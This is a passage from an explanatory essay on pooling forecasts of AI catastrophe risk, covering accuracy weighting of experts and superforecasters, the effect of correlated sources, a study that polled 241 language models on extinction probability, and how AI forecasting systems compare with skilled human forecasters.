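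The tournament's experts and superforecasters look like the first case, since their overall accuracy was nearly the same. The public looks more like the second, which is a good reason to leave its forecasts out of a pooled figure. Within the tournament, weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed the risk estimates very little, because accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates.

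Cooke's method also assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. Nobody knows whether it does for AI catastrophe, so weights far from equal are hard to defend. Giving the experts modestly more weight seems reasonable, because they were less wrong about AI. With equal weights, the mean of the two groups' 2040 figures is 1.5%. Weighting the experts two to one gives 1.9%, and four to one gives 2.2%. A reader who trusts the superforecasters' caution about how quickly the world changes, and weights them four to one, gets 0.8%.

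### Sources that share their opinions

Weighting sources by accuracy doesn't correct for overlap between them. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power share much of their evidence and often draw on the same people, though Sarma and colleagues describe them as independent methods and argue that their common shift towards earlier AGI strengthens the signal. LEAP's 60 superforecasters come from the US government tournament that gave rise to the term or from the company Good Judgment, which also certified seven of the eight in the conditional-trees study. On the Millennium question, many of LEAP's high forecasters cited the same remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year or so away, so treating each forecast as independent evidence would count that remark many times.

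Copied estimates can noticeably shift an average. Suppose a survey's estimate is 10%, two other sources copy that figure, and a fourth, independent source gives 1%. The mean of all four is 7.75%, but the mean of the two independent estimates is 5.5%.

A standard formula shows how quickly the value of extra sources runs out. If n sources are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

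n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With ρ = 0.5, two sources are worth 1.3, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Language models are an extreme case. On 6 November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, put the Expert Survey's extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the human researchers. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, all 241 answers would count as about two independent opinions, and if it were 0.9, they would count as 1.1.

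Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. The answers can't all come from the 10% median in the latest Expert Survey, because half the models came out before 5 March 2026 and AI Impacts published that figure in September. Earlier polls and the many public statements of "about 10%" are more likely sources.

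More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, which doesn't fit simple copying. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Greater capability may lead to higher estimates, or the expensive models may only have learned from different texts or been trained differently in how to answer. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. Retraining some models without any published estimates and asking them again would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, adding the models' 10% to an average of human forecasts mostly gives extra weight to people whose opinions are already in the average.

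### AI systems as forecasters

Kauk's models had no web access. Systems built for forecasting, by contrast, lead a model such as Claude through a long research process, in which the model searches for evidence and hands parts of the job to other copies of itself. These systems have become very good at ordinary questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup. The author, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

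AI matched the benchmark's superforecaster score earlier than expected. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Matching the score isn't quite the same as beating it, but this looks like another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before July, argues that the benchmark makes AI look better than it is. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to numbers matters more than judgment. New AI entries also arrive every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. If each of 20 entries had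 an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%.

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms of the benchmark are sound. They apply less to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines forecast the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment also reported that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets, but that lead dates from early 2026 and may no longer exist.

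For AI risk, the type of question matters more than the overall ranking. Many of the most useful risk estimates are conditional, including LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Specialists expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

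Forecasts for 2040 have no track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one AI forecasting system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by that year. It answered 7%, reasoning that vaccines, funding, public uptake and measurement would all have to succeed. Listing the conditions that must all be met suits a health campaign, but for extinction it would favour a low number from the start, as it did for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.
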